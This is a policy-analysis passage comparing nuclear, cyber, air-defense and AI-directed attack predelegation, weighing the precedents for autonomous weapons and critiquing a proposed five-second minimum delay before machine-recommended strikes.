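Speed matters in cyber war as it does in nuclear war. But a cyber attack may do its damage before any commander has gathered evidence, so the true equivalent of predelegation might be an automatic response. Cyber attacks can also come as a surprise, because attackers keep finding new methods. That makes it hard to write precise conditions in advance, so the permission has to be looser and therefore more dangerous. The case for relying on specialists applies to both kinds of war, since few political leaders understand the technology.

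A cyber attack is harder to attribute than a missile strike, because radar can show where a ballistic missile came from, while hackers often work through computers in other countries. The stakes are also lower because the damage from a cyber attack is often temporary, which gives a government less reason to accept the risks of predelegation. Feaver and Geers expect cyber commanders to have looser rules than nuclear ones for the same reason. Both points make sense, because lower stakes reduce the harm a mistake can do as well as the need to act early.

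Feaver and Geers conclude that predelegating cyber authority is much easier to justify for defense than for offense. An administrator can block malicious traffic without knowing who sent it, but striking back requires identifying the attacker and could harm bystanders, since the attacking computer may also be serving a hospital. Large offensive operations take months to prepare, which leaves time to ask for authorization. Even so, they expect predelegated cyber authority to spread beyond defense, as nuclear authority did.

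Limits set in advance have mattered in cyber attacks. According to CNAS, the Stuxnet worm spread from Iran's centrifuges to computers in 150 countries, but its built-in safeguards kept it from damaging those computers. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage.

The same method applies to weapons that search for targets on land and attack without approval. Speed and surprise matter less because an attacker usually chooses when to begin, though speed still matters against targets that may soon move, such as mobile launchers. The weapon has to distinguish a military truck from a civilian one rather than trace an attack to its source. Missing a chance to destroy a truck is rarely as bad as losing a ship.

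The reason for predelegation that applies best to autonomous weapons is the need to keep working when an enemy jams communications. ARI calls this the strongest argument for autonomy, but notes that nobody can stop a weapon's mistake while its link is jammed. Naval captains and nuclear commanders also had authority to fire if they were cut off, but they were people who could decide to wait.

### Four kinds of advance permission

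The table compares the main precedents with AI-directed attack, for which most entries come from Deveraux's scenarios.

| | Nuclear commanders | Air-defense crews | Automatic ship defense | AI-directed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Attacking forces, or whole countries in retaliation | Aircraft, missiles and drones | Mostly missiles and aircraft approaching the ship | Vehicles, radars and command posts, possibly people |
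| Area | One battle up to whole countries | An assigned zone | From about a mile for Phalanx to much farther for Aegis | Any search zone a commander sets, perhaps deep in enemy territory |
| Duration | Years, but usable only while the president is out of reach | A stated period | While the automatic mode is on | Until the time limit or the fuel runs out |
| Reversibility | Bombers could turn back, missiles could not | Crews can abort some missiles | Crews can abort some missiles but no shells | The weapon can turn back until its final dive, if the link works |
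| Ability to identify | Attacker often clear, scale and purpose unclear | IFF, radar tracks and flight plans, all of which have failed | Speed and heading, plus IFF on Aegis | A sensor match, usually with no IFF reply to check |
| Feedback from use | None | Decades of combat, tests and accidents | Decades of drills and accidents, with few known automatic shots in combat | Little, because many strikes would go unobserved |
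| Means of revocation | An order, once contact returns | An order by voice or text | A switch on the ship | A radio order, a time limit or self-destruction |

The difference in target type weakens the precedent considerably. Few harmless objects fly low and fast at a warship. Deveraux suggests that a weapon could find a command post by looking for tents with heavy radio emissions, but a field hospital or an aid agency's camp might look much the same. As a remedy, he would let commanders limit the weapon to distinctive targets such as air-defense systems and tracked vehicles. This would prevent many of the worst mistakes, though he admits that limiting every such weapon this way would make it much less useful.

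Identification is harder on land, but the record gives little reason to think it is easy elsewhere. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. His snipers, machine gunners and the radio intercepts all seemed to agree. He authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong place, wounding two Rangers. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but cannot replace human judgment in close combat on the ground.

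Ramos is probably right about close combat, but he overestimates how easily sensors can tell targets apart in the air, where Flights 655 and 752, the Tornado and the Gettysburg's Super Hornet were all misidentified. His own story also helps the defenders of autonomy, since an experienced officer with every advantage still got it wrong. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. In her brief in Erskine's collection, Deeks advises states not to replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily. Testers can measure how accurately a machine recognizes tanks, but they would find it much harder to measure how accurately it judges whether a man is surrendering.

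Area and duration also weaken the precedent, since the opportunities for mistakes grow with both. The munitions of 2003 each scanned less than 0.02 square kilometers, and a drone searching 10 square kilometers covers more than 500 times as much. Defenders of the precedent can fairly reply that commanders control both area and duration. A two-hour search of empty desert is much closer to the old practice than a week-long search of a city.

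The new weapons may be better in only one respect, which is that they are easier to stop. Deveraux imagines drones that guard a road in place of land mines. A commander could switch them off to let civilians through, and they would leave no explosives in the ground for children to find. A drone's permission to fire can also expire when its fuel runs out, whereas an expiry time would have defeated the purpose of a nuclear commander's authority. Jamming would prevent the commander from switching the drones off, but their permission could still expire with their fuel. Even with a working link, a stop order helps only if someone notices the mistake before the next strike.

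The lack of feedback may be the hardest problem to fix. The Navy and the Army learned from their mistakes because they usually found out whom they had hit. If a drone destroys a bus far behind enemy lines, its owners may record a destroyed launcher and send out more drones with the same fault. Deveraux recommends follow-up surveillance and a reporting system, but follow-up is least likely in areas that are too dangerous for crewed aircraft or out of radio contact.

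Nuclear predelegation is no help here, since no commander ever used the authority.

### Five seconds to decide

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. Systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it but would have to notify Congress.

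The number comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not gain even a minimal understanding of the situation, and beyond about seven, extra time helped less. ARI also cites research in which position reports that arrived ten seconds late made it harder to tell friend from foe. This finding concerns old data, so it does not show that thinking for longer than ten seconds is harmful. Drivers also look at a familiar kind of road, while a missile operator looks at symbols on a screen. Five seconds is probably too short for real judgment, and ARI describes it only as a minimum.

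The main objection is that the delay gives an advantage to an opponent who does not wait. The size of that advantage depends on how long the weapons take to arrive. Suppose two missile launchers detect each other at the same moment and one fires immediately. The side that waits five seconds still gets its shot off if the incoming missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, but not if it takes four. The delays also add up to five minutes for a force that makes 60 such decisions one after another.

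ARI concedes that a rival fighting at machine speed would gain from the rule, but argues that American forces already tolerate delays from slow data links, and that exemptions and waivers cover the urgent cases. In a hard war, commanders might waive the rule so often that it would hardly restrain them. They would still have to report the waivers to Congress, which would then know how often machines were firing without a pause.

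A more serious objection is that the rule might not have prevented the accidents on record. The operator near Tehran had 43 seconds, and the captain of the Vincennes had more than three minutes. Both had time but the wrong information. The rule might have helped White, because a five-second pause after the launchers went to ready could have let the officer realize Patriot was about to fire. But the crews thought they were shooting at a ballistic missile, so the exemption for incoming weapons would presumably have covered them.

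The proposal also requires only that five seconds pass, whether or not the operator spends them on that target. If a machine recommends ten targets at once, all ten waits can run at the same time, which leaves the operator half a second for each. A better rule would require five seconds of one person's attention per target. The officer in the earlier example who approved 200 vehicles in two minutes would then need almost 17 minutes, or eight more officers to finish in the same time.
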